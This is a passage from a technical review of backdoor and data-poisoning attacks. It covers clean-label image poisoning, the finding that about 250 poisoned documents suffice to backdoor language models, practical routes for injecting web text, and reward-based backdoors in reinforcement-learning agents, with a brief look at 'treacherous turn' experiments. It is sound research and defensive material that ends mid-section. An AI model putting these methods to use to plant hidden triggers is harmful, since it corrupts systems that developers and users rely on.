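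The attacker is also limited to images that already belong to the target class. If a dataset has 100 equally large classes, altering every image in one of them changes only 1% of the data. A low poisoning rate across the dataset can therefore mean that a large share of the target class is poisoned. In *Checkerboard*, the attack needed 520 poisoned images to reach an 84% success rate on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Those images made up 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class. With 460 poisoned images, the success rate was 59%.

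The same paper has one of the few recent comparisons in which every attack poisons the same number of images. It tested ten clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images each, or 0.04% of the dataset. Five of the nine older attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, including those of Turner and colleagues (0.6%) and Souri and colleagues (0.7%). The best of the nine, which makes larger, visible edits to the images, succeeded 35% of the time. The paper's own attack succeeded 95.7% of the time. This attack takes a third approach, which *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes as designing an unusually strong trigger. The trigger pattern changes each pixel only slightly, but it is so unlike anything in natural photographs that networks learn it even from easily recognised images.

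Twenty images is fewer than the 75 mislabelled ones in the BadNets test, although the networks and triggers were different. Using correct labels may therefore hinder the attacker much less than the early work implied, at least for some networks. The attack was less effective on two transformers, a newer type of network, succeeding 36% and 50% of the time with 20 images.

All these figures depend heavily on the test setup. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first reproduced two of the attacks under conditions close to the original ones, with success rates of 86% for Turner and colleagues' attack and 69% for Saha and colleagues'. When they then trained standard networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with random crops and flips, 500 poisoned images and a tighter limit on pixel changes, the rates fell to 1% and 2.7%. The second test may understate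 how well Turner and colleagues' attack works, because it allowed only one small patch, whereas they had introduced a four-corner trigger to cope with crops and flips.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also object to measuring the attacker's budget as a percentage. When they kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the dataset size, success rates changed substantially and in no consistent direction. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Yasur, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 methods and still counts evaluation among the field's open problems. It proposes a standard format for reporting results so that readers can compare attacks.

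## Language models: how many poisoned documents it takes

A language model learns to predict text. Software splits each training document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network gives a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the loss is an average over all $N$ tokens in the dataset:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\big(w_t \mid \text{the tokens before } w_t\big)$$

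Each token $w_t$ is the label for the text before it, so anyone who writes a document writes both the inputs and the labels. An attacker can write an ordinary passage, insert the trigger and continue with the target output. A reviewer has no separate label to check, and although the document may look odd, nobody reads the whole dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that attacks on uncurated data do not need the careful disguises that researchers developed for curated image sets.

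Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens for each parameter, or adjustable weight. An attack that needs a fixed share of the data therefore becomes harder as models grow, while one that needs a fixed number of documents becomes easier because a larger dataset has more places to put them.

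### The 250-document experiments

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, with the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning at the time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. In each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

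The backdoor was meant to make the model output gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Researchers can measure gibberish output during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to study at this stage, because the model has not yet learned to refuse them.

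Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Text with a perplexity of 20 is as hard to predict as a series of random picks from 20 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since the text was by then noticeably worse.

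The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, where the increase was over 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but its backdoor was about as strong and appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each model's data this is, and how many documents an attacker would need to control 0.1%.

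| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Model size and the amount of data increase together in this table, so the effect of one could have offset the effect of the other. The extra runs on the two smaller models help rule this out. In those runs, the amount of clean text varied fourfold while each model's size stayed the same, and the attack worked about equally well.

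In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used a different target behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run, with between 0.1% and 5% of the examples poisoned. Success rates were similar after the same number of poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples used for one update of the weights. This may be because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. In a real attack, a few hundred documents spread across the web would rarely end up in the same batch.

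### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of example conversations, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Souly and colleagues poisoned this stage in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The poisoned examples paired harmful questions containing the trigger with answers, and an equal number of clean examples paired harmful questions with refusals. The rest of the data was harmless. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. They fitted a curve to the results, with $n$ for the size of the dataset and $m$ for the number of poisoned examples:

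$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \; n^{-0.86^{\,m}}$$

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation, so the formula's exact form is tentative.

They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold with a different attack, whose poisoned examples contained only a one-word agreement to help and no harmful text. The models almost always gave that reply to triggered prompts once the data included about 50 such examples. This held for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples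 and for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The number is nearly constant only if the rest of the set-up stays the same. When Souly and colleagues reduced the size of the training steps for GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90. The choice of examples also matters. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), Muhamed, Diab and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different sets of poisoned examples, keeping everything else fixed, including the number of examples. Success rates ranged from 3% to 80%. Tests with randomly chosen examples can therefore seriously underestimate what a careful attacker could do.

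### Training on clean data afterwards

Souly and colleagues also continued training some poisoned models on clean data. In Pythia, the success rate of the German backdoor declined slowly over at least 1,700 further updates. The rate of decline depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the earlier training, but the researchers had only three such comparisons and so did not draw a general rule. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor. Clean training soon made this rare, which helps the attacker because the backdoor becomes harder to discover by accident.

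In the Llama experiments, placing all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning made the attack much weaker. After 100,000 clean examples, the success rate was close to zero however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Clean data weakens a backdoor faster when it opposes the target behaviour. To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues took the models that switched to German and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. This is encouraging because developers do train models to refuse harmful requests, but the fine-tuning was a simplified version of the training that commercial models receive.

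### Why the number hardly grows

It may seem strange that 20 times as much clean text does not drown out the poison. As the clean data grows, the poisoned share $\rho$ falls, and the triggered examples have less weight in the average loss. But a larger dataset also takes more updates to get through. If each batch holds $B$ documents, one pass over $n$ documents takes $n/B$ updates, and an average batch contains $\rho B$ poisoned documents. The total over the whole pass is

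$$\frac{n}{B} \times \rho B = \rho n,$$

which is simply the number of poisoned documents. Each of them pushes the weights towards the target output once, no matter how long training lasts.

The clean updates in between could cancel these pushes only by changing what the model does after the trigger. A rare trigger almost never appears in clean text, so clean documents rarely contradict the backdoor. Similarly, the clean pictures could not affect the weight of the pixel that was black in all of them. In a real network, the same weights affect many behaviors, which may be why clean training still slowly weakens the backdoor. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this offsets some of the dilution.

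The result fits Manoj and Blum's theorem on two-class classifiers, which also gives a number of poisoned examples that does not depend on the amount of clean data, though that number can be large.

The share of poisoned data does matter when the poison has no trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of the corrupted share. Because this kind of damage affects ordinary text, training on any clean document helps counteract it.

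### When one poisoned example is enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in some models. The attacker picks a random direction from the origin, places one example along it, and gives that example the target label. Adding a large enough multiple of the example to any later input triggers the backdoor.

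The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier with weights $f$, which gives an input $x$ the score $f \cdot x$. The training method in the proof keeps adjusting the weights until the poisoned example $x_p$ scores at least 1, unless clean examples pull too hard the other way. A constant $C$ limits how strongly any one example can pull. While its score is below 1, the poisoned example adds $Cr^2$ to its own score. Suppose that the $n$ clean examples have length at most $R$ and that the cosine of the angle between each of them and $x_p$ is at most $\tau$ in size. Each can then lower the score by at most $C\tau R r$, so

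$$f \cdot x_p \;\ge\; C r^2 - n\,C\tau R\, r$$

The attack works if $r$ is large enough to make the right-hand side greater than 1:

$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\Big)$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most others, so $\tau$ is small. If the clean data have no component along that direction, $\tau = 0$ and the condition becomes $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$, however many clean examples there are. Otherwise $r$ has to grow with $n$, because the single example must be very large to offset the many clean ones.

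The attacker needs to know $R$, $n$, $C$, the type of model, the training method and the range of the model's outputs, but does not need to see the clean data. The proof for neural networks covers networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. It also assumes very wide layers, no constant terms, weights that stay close to their random starting values, and an attacker who knows how sharply the output changes near the poisoned example.

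In tests on seven small datasets, one poisoned example was enough to plant a backdoor every time. For a network trained to tell vehicles from animals in the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no larger than the largest ordinary image, but the trigger added at test time was about four times as large. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a defender would notice the poisoned example or the trigger.

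The proof does not show that one web page can plant a backdoor in a language model. It does not cover transformers, which language models use, and a document has no equivalent of $r$, because its author has to choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary and cannot make them larger. The experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor, are more relevant evidence for language models.

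### How far the 250-document result extends

Producing gibberish is a very simple target behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder one, in which a model that operates a computer runs a command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, about 240 times as much poisoned text as in 250 of the gibberish documents. In their most successful set-up, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, even after further training on clean data, including reinforcement learning. The attack still worked some of the time when only 0.0005% of the dataset, or about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned. But every model in the study trained on the same amount of text, so these results do not show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share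 of the dataset. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

The models were also small by current standards. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters should train on 11 trillion tokens, 42 times as many as the largest model in the 250-document experiments was trained on. The result held over a 20-fold increase in data, and the explanation above gives some reason to expect it to hold for larger models, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

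Souly and colleagues also put their documents directly into the training set. A real attacker would have to get them past the software that collects and filters web text.

### Getting text into a web-scale dataset

Carlini and colleagues studied whether outsiders could poison training data. One way is to buy expired domains, which works against image datasets that are only lists of links. They estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets.

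Wikipedia editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and any edit present when a snapshot is taken stays in it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could reach 6.5% of English articles, though they expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below this. Even so, Souly and colleagues calculate that 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, which is far more than the attack in their experiments needed.

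Carlini and colleagues did not alter any dataset or edit any article. They also searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains this way, and found no malicious case.

Most pretraining text comes from broad crawls of the web, and Wikipedia is a small part of it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comments would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for length, language and quality:

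$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get text into 250 training documents. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach that many pages.

However, their comparison with the 250-document result is too favorable to the attacker. Their inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the earlier experiments were much longer and consisted mostly of random tokens. Gibberish is also easier to remove than false claims. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they tested. The 0.13% figure comes from simulated comments and one open-source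 set of filters, and it may be too high if websites block automated posts.

Graf and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor. This poisoning had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the models chose the favoured company about 20 percentage points more often than clean models. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the difference was less than 3 points in the two largest models.

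### Proposed safeguards

For datasets made of links, Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a kind of checksum, so that the downloading software can discard any file that no longer matches. Six of the datasets they studied adopted this. However, harmless changes, such as resizing an image, also alter the hash, so the software discards those files too. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash.

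For Wikipedia, they suggest saving articles in random order, so that an attacker cannot time an edit, or delaying each snapshot's release while trusted editors correct it. They estimate that extending the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure would stop an edit that looks legitimate to a human editor.

General web crawls are harder to protect because a page has no trusted original to compare it with, no editor responsible for checking it, and no limit on how much it can legitimately change. Developers could trust information only if it appears on many separate sites, which would force an attacker to poison more of them. Graf and colleagues propose that developers filter comments separately from the main text of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare successive copies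 of a page to find newly added material. Website owners could help by requiring logins and limiting how often people can post. Graf and colleagues did not test any of these measures.

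## LavaWorld: why dataset poisoning does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning

The attacks on images, files and text all depend on examples that exist before training begins. Online reinforcement learning has no such examples, because the agent produces its training data as it plays. LavaWorld, a small grid game in which the TrojAI team trained backdoored agents, is simple enough to show what this changes for an attacker.

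The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and has to reach a green goal square in the bottom right. A line of lava squares with one gap lies across its path, and stepping on lava ends the episode (one play of the game) in failure. The line and the gap move from episode to episode. The agent receives the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it as a grid of numbers, and it can move forward, turn left or turn right. Reese and colleagues give the reward for reaching the goal at step $t$ as

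$$R = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{T}$$

where $T$ is the maximum number of steps in an episode. If $T$ is 100, an agent that arrives at step 20 gets 0.82 and one that arrives at step 80 gets 0.28. It gets 0 for everything else, including stepping on lava. The attacker wants an agent that plays well until a trigger appears and then walks into the lava.

### No examples to edit

The BadNets procedure starts by copying some of the training images. This step fails in LavaWorld because there is no dataset to copy from before training, only a program that runs the game and a network with random weights. The agent's observations depend on moves it has not made yet.

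*Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the TrojAI agents, therefore describes the dataset as "a dynamic environment". In the programme's software, a user building a backdoored classifier specifies how to poison a dataset, while a user building a backdoored agent sets up an environment that can be poisoned (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020, *The TrojAI Software Framework*).

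An attacker could edit the data as they arrive, but *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) lists three reasons why this is harder than poisoning a classifier. First, the attacker can change only the current round of data, although the best change depends on the whole training run. Second, successive steps depend on one another, unlike the images in a classifier's training set. If an agent learns to turn left at some point, it will see different squares from then on. Third, to predict those later observations, the attacker would have to know how the environment responds to each action.

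### No labels to change

Suppose the attacker can edit the record as it comes in. The recorded action looks like a label, so the attacker might add the trigger to an observation where the agent turned left and overwrite "left" with "forward".

The edit would teach a classifier to answer "forward", but it has no consistent effect on the agent, because the update makes "forward" more or less likely depending on how well the agent did afterwards. To get a reliable effect, the attacker has to make the target action appear rewarding. Ashcraft and colleagues found that changing the reward "seems to be mandatory" in their attacks, although *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) presents a backdoor that needs no change to the rewards.

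### The agent has to try the target action

A reward scores only the action that the agent took, whereas a label gives the right answer even when the network gave a different one. If the agent never steps on lava while the trigger is present, it never receives the reward that the attacker put there and so cannot learn from it.

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning agents, poisoned as few as 20,000 of 80 million training steps. If an attacker relabels 20,000 images, the network gets 20,000 examples of the target output. But if an agent has a 0.1% chance of choosing the target action at each of 20,000 triggered steps, it will choose it about

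$$20{,}000 \times 0.001 = 20$$

times, and only those 20 steps can show it that the action pays.

The update rule leads to the same figure. The advantage $A(a)$ of an action is the return the agent can expect after taking it, minus the average over all the actions it might have taken. Write $\pi^+$ and $A^+$ for the probability and advantage of the target action. In a basic policy-gradient method, the average push on that action's score at a triggered step is

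$$\underbrace{\pi^+(1-\pi^+)A^+}_{\text{agent takes the target action}} \;-\; \underbrace{\pi^+\sum_{a \ne a^+}\pi(a)A(a)}_{\text{agent takes another action}} \;=\; \pi^+A^+$$

The two terms combine so simply because the advantages, weighted by the probability of each action, add up to zero. When the attacker's target has a very low probability, a classifier learns it fastest, but an agent hardly learns it at all. At a probability of 0.001, the push on the classifier is $1 - 0.001 = 0.999$, while the average push on an agent whose target action has an advantage of 1 is only 0.001.

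The figure of 20 assumes that the chance stays at 0.1%, but a few rewarded attempts raise it, so later triggered steps produce more attempts. An untrained LavaWorld agent also chooses among only three actions, so it moves forward about a third of the time. However, it may need several correct moves to reach the lava, and a particular sequence of five random moves comes up on average once in 243 tries. Training software often includes a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour, which helps to keep rare actions from disappearing.

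An attacker with enough access can avoid the problem by choosing the agent's action. Kiourti and colleagues tested two attacks. In the stronger one, the attacker replaced the agent's choice with the target action at half of the poisoned steps. In the weaker one, the attacker could change only observations and rewards, and had to wait for the agent to choose the target action.

### Poisoned experience does not last

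A poisoned image stays in the training set, and the network trains on it again on every pass. Many reinforcement learning methods use each piece of experience briefly and then discard it. One of these is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which the TrojAI team used for LavaWorld.

Karra and colleagues give the settings for an earlier agent that learned the Atari game Boxing. Ten copies of the game ran in parallel for 128 steps each. The software made three passes over these 1,280 steps to update the policy, then collected new steps. Training took about 21.5 million steps, or 17,000 such rounds, and each poisoned step directly affected only one round.

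The attacker therefore cannot deliver a batch of poisoned examples and leave. A backdoor planted early might survive for a while, since experience without the trigger rarely contradicts it. But it might also fade, as it did in the Llama models that Souly and colleagues poisoned only at the start of fine-tuning. According to *BAFFLE* (2022), research on online agents often assumes that the attacker can break into the environment or manipulate the training process, which is hard in practice.

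### Altering the game

The TrojAI team poisoned the source of the data by building a second version of LavaWorld that changes what the agent observes and, more importantly, what it is rewarded for. In the simplest attack, the trigger was an arithmetic change to every number in the observation, which produced values that do not occur in the ordinary game.

Reese and colleagues explain the altered reward in words: with the trigger present, the agent gets a positive reward for entering lava, which shrinks with time, and nothing for reaching the goal. If the reward for lava shrinks at the usual rate and $T$ is 100, the rewards at step 20 are:

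| Event at step 20 | Ordinary game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0.82 | 0 |
| Entering lava | 0 | 0.82 |

The formula printed beside this explanation does not match it. Taken literally, the formula gives no reward for lava and 0.18 for the goal. Ashcraft and colleagues print the same formula but write that lava earns a reward and the goal earns 0.

Removing the reward for the goal matters as much as adding one for lava. An agent that enters lava gives up whatever it could have earned later in the episode, and *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that a fixed bonus for the target action can be too small to make up for that loss. In the altered LavaWorld, the agent gives up nothing by entering lava because reaching the goal no longer earns a reward.

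The team then trained each agent on eight ordinary games and two altered ones in parallel. If $\rho$ is the share of altered play, here 0.2, the agent maximises roughly

$$J(\theta) = (1-\rho)\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\,G\,]}_{\text{ordinary games}} \;+\; \rho\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\,\bar G\,]}_{\text{altered games}}$$

where $\bar G$ is the return computed with the altered rewards. This has the same form as the poisoned loss for a classifier. But a classifier's weights affect only its answers to a fixed set of examples, whereas here the policy $\pi_\theta$ also determines which experiences enter the two averages.

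The altered game keeps producing triggered experience throughout training, and that experience always suits the agent's current skill. Training ran for up to 5 million steps, of which about a million came from altered games. Even if the agent had only a 0.1% chance of trying the target action at each of those million steps, it would try it about 1,000 times.

Ashcraft and colleagues report on 119 backdoored agents of two network designs. Without the trigger, the agents reached the goal in 98–99% of episodes, and with it they entered lava in 98%. The team selected agents that had learned both behaviours, so these figures describe only successful attempts to plant a backdoor.

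### A trigger made of ordinary lava

An attacker may not be able to alter the data that a trained agent's network receives from its sensors. The team therefore made Randomized LavaWorld, in which ten lava squares are placed at random. The trigger is five lava squares that form a cross. This pattern can occur by chance in the ordinary game, so in principle the attacker has to change only the reward. From when the agent sees the cross until the episode ends, it gets a reward only for entering one of those five squares.

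Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, had already tried this in a similar game, where the trigger was a short line of lava meeting a longer one. Their agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and entered the trigger pattern in 94 of 100 with it.

Ten lava squares scattered at random over the 81 open squares of a walled 11-by-11 grid form a cross in only about one layout in 2,000. This keeps the victim from discovering the backdoor by accident, but relying on chance would also give the agent very little experience with the trigger. The team therefore placed the cross in or near the agent's view in the altered games. That goes beyond changing the reward, although the ordinary game could still produce every observation.

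The selected agents succeeded in 100% of ordinary episodes and 93% of triggered ones. Clean agents scored 23–25% on the triggered episodes, probably because the scoring counted reaching the goal as correct if the agent had not seen the cross. The backdoor therefore accounts for only part of the 93%.

### How often the attack worked

The ratio of ordinary to altered games needed tuning. Reese and colleagues write that several ratios worked, but that there tended to be a "sweet spot" that depended on the game, trigger, target behaviour and training method. Ashcraft and Karra found that 10–20% triggered data often worked. Less can be enough, since Kiourti and colleagues needed only 0.025%, and Ashcraft and colleagues call their own method "arguably inefficient".

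The team used two more games. In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object in a room, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the far end. If the wall colours form a particular pattern, the trigger, the agent should choose the other object instead. Early agents often chose the other object when the colours only resembled the trigger, so the team replaced four of the eight ordinary games with ones whose walls almost matched it, and rewarded agents for choosing the matching object in those games.

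In Modified Safety Gymnasium, a simulated three-wheeled car has to reach a green circle and avoid a red one while blocks move around the car. The trigger is two blocks that hold fixed positions relative to the car, and the target behaviour is to drive to the red circle. Another vehicle or robot could produce a trigger like this without access to the car's software.

Ashcraft and colleagues also counted how many of all their training runs met a success-rate threshold of 95%. These runs cover more triggers and settings than the selected agents above.

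| Game | Clean agents that learned the task | Poisoned agents that learned the task | Poisoned agents that learned the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 92.2% | 93.1% | 53.8% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 100% | 83.9% | 13.4% |
| Colorful Memory | 50.0% | 86.1% | 67.2% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

The attack was most reliable in the car game, where the agent had the least to discover. The car gets a small reward whenever it moves in the right direction. The altered game reverses this, so the car can learn to approach the red circle before reaching it. In Colorful Memory, the target behaviour is one of only two choices at the end of the corridor. In the two lava games, the agent gets no reward until it has entered the lava, and in the randomised version only five squares give the reward.

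This is what we would expect from the exploration problem, but the games also differ in their networks, triggers and training methods. In Randomized LavaWorld, the team began with ordinary games only, so the agents had learned to avoid lava before they met the trigger. This made training easier, although the exploration problem would lead us to expect it to be harder.

The team also looked for a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an agent that hides an unwanted behaviour until its overseers can no longer prevent it. They built simple games with an observer and rewards that favoured such a turn, but no agent learned one through ordinary training. They could easily produce similar behaviour by poisoning the training or having an agent imitate examples of it.

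### Stored experience

These results show that agents are not safe merely because they have no dataset. Still, dataset poisoning, in which the attacker edits a fixed set of labelled examples once and leaves the rest to the victim, does not carry over directly. The TrojAI attack does borrow from it, and Ashcraft and colleagues describe their method as the BadNets approach adapted to agents. But their attacker ran the training, like the dishonest contractor in *BadNets*. Someone who can only contribute files has no obvious way to do the same to an agent that learns entirely from its own play.

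One objection is that many agents do keep something like a dataset. Deep Q-networks (DQN), for example, store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Rathbun and colleagues consider an attacker who waits until an episode has ended, then edits some of its observations and rewards before it enters the buffer. According to *Angel or Demon* (2026), altering less than 1% of the stored steps can be enough to plant a backdoor.

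A replay buffer removes some of the obstacles. It gives the attacker finished records to edit, and each record can influence many updates. Exploration also matters less, because DQN can learn an action's value from a step the agent never took. An attacker who can write the target action and a high reward into a stored step does not have to wait for the agent to try that action. *Angel or Demon* notes that changing the action can strengthen the attack when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, since the agent may rarely choose the target action by itself.

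Even so, the buffer is empty when training starts, and new steps usually replace old ones once it is full. The attacker still needs access during training and has to influence the agent through rewards.

The objection is stronger for offline reinforcement learning, where an attacker can edit the fixed dataset once, as in *BAFFLE*, and do nothing more. The agent still learns from rewards, though. In imitation learning, which *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) uses to plant a backdoor, the network learns to copy recorded actions. Each action therefore serves as a label, and the BadNets procedure works much as it does for images.

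## TrojDRL and SleeperNets: changing an agent's observations and rewards during training

The TrojAI team planted its backdoors by changing the game itself. An attacker can also leave the game unchanged and alter the observations, rewards and sometimes actions that pass between it and the agent. Kiourti and colleagues took this approach in TrojDRL. Later researchers have mostly tried to make this kind of attack more reliable or harder to notice.

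### TrojDRL: a fixed reward for the target action

Kiourti and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Q*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. Their trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen. At regular intervals during training, the attacker added the patch to what the agent saw and replaced the game's reward for that step with $+1$ if the agent took the target action and $-1$ otherwise.

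The penalty matters as much as the bonus. These agents used an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) estimates the value of each state. The update makes an action more likely if its outcome is better than the critic's estimate. If every triggered step earned $+1$, the critic would learn to assign a high value to any state with the patch, and the updates would not favor any action over the others.

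The weak attacker changes only observations and rewards, and could do this by supplying a tampered environment. The strong attacker, who might be a hired trainer, also forces the agent's actions. This attacker forces the target action at half of the triggered steps and some other action at the rest, so the agent sees equal numbers of bonuses and penalties.

Forcing actions gets around the exploration problem. Write $\pi^+$ for the probability that the agent would choose the target action by itself, and ignore any later rewards. With bonuses and penalties in equal numbers, the critic settles at 0, so the target action has an advantage of $+1$ and the others have $-1$. The average push on the target action's score is then

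$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\pi^+)(+1) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}(-\pi^+)(-1) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2},$$

however unlikely the action was to begin with. Without forcing, the push is $\pi^+A^+$. If $\pi^+$ is 0.001, the critic expects a reward close to $-1$, the advantage $A^+$ is about 2, and the push is only 0.002.

In the experiments this made little difference. Breakout has four actions, so an untrained agent already tries the target action about a quarter of the time. Across the games, poisoning 0.025% of the training steps could be enough to implant the backdoor, and the backdoored agents took the target action 99–100% of the time when the patch was present. The table shows the average number of observations a Breakout agent received before it lost a life.

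| Breakout agent | With the patch | Without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 723 | 613 |
| Backdoored by the strong attacker | 24 | 660 |
| Backdoored by the weak attacker | 26 | 621 |
| Backdoored to act at random | 20 | 741 |

The numbers in the last column vary so much between trials, with standard deviations of 364 to 549, that the differences between them mean little. With the patch, the backdoored agents lasted about as long as the ball takes to return to the paddle, so they usually missed the first ball.

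The last row of the table comes from an untargeted attack, in which the attacker forces a random action at each triggered step and rewards it. The agent learns to behave erratically when it sees the patch. Teaching this behavior required more poisoned steps than teaching a single action, and smaller patches also required more poisoned steps.

### BadRL: choosing which steps to poison

TrojDRL adds its trigger at regular intervals, whatever is happening in the game. Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, consider this wasteful. At the start of a round of Breakout, for example, one wrong move does no harm. They give each state an attack value, which measures how much the target action would cost the agent there:

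$$V_A(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a) \;-\; Q^*(s,a^+)$$

Here $a^+$ is the target action, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The attacker poisons a step only if its attack value is among the highest seen so far. To estimate $Q^*$, the attacker needs a simulator of the ordinary task to practise on.

Cui and colleagues also adjusted the trigger's pixels until learning the backdoor and learning the game changed the network's weights in similar directions, so that ordinary training would be less likely to erase the backdoor. With 0.002–0.003% of training steps poisoned, the trigger made agents take the target action every time in all four Atari games tested. With equally little poisoning, TrojDRL did almost as well in Pong but succeeded only 16–35% of the time in the other three games.

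BadRL also uses the trigger sparingly once the agent is in use. In Breakout, the attacker showed the trigger in 0.47% of observations and reduced the agent's score by 85%. However, Cui and colleagues measured the attack's success only on observations where the attacker chose to show the trigger. The attack could score well on that measure even if the agent ignored the trigger in other observations.

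*TooBadRL* (2025) also optimises when the trigger appears, which parts of the observation it changes and what values it uses.

### Why a fixed reward can fail

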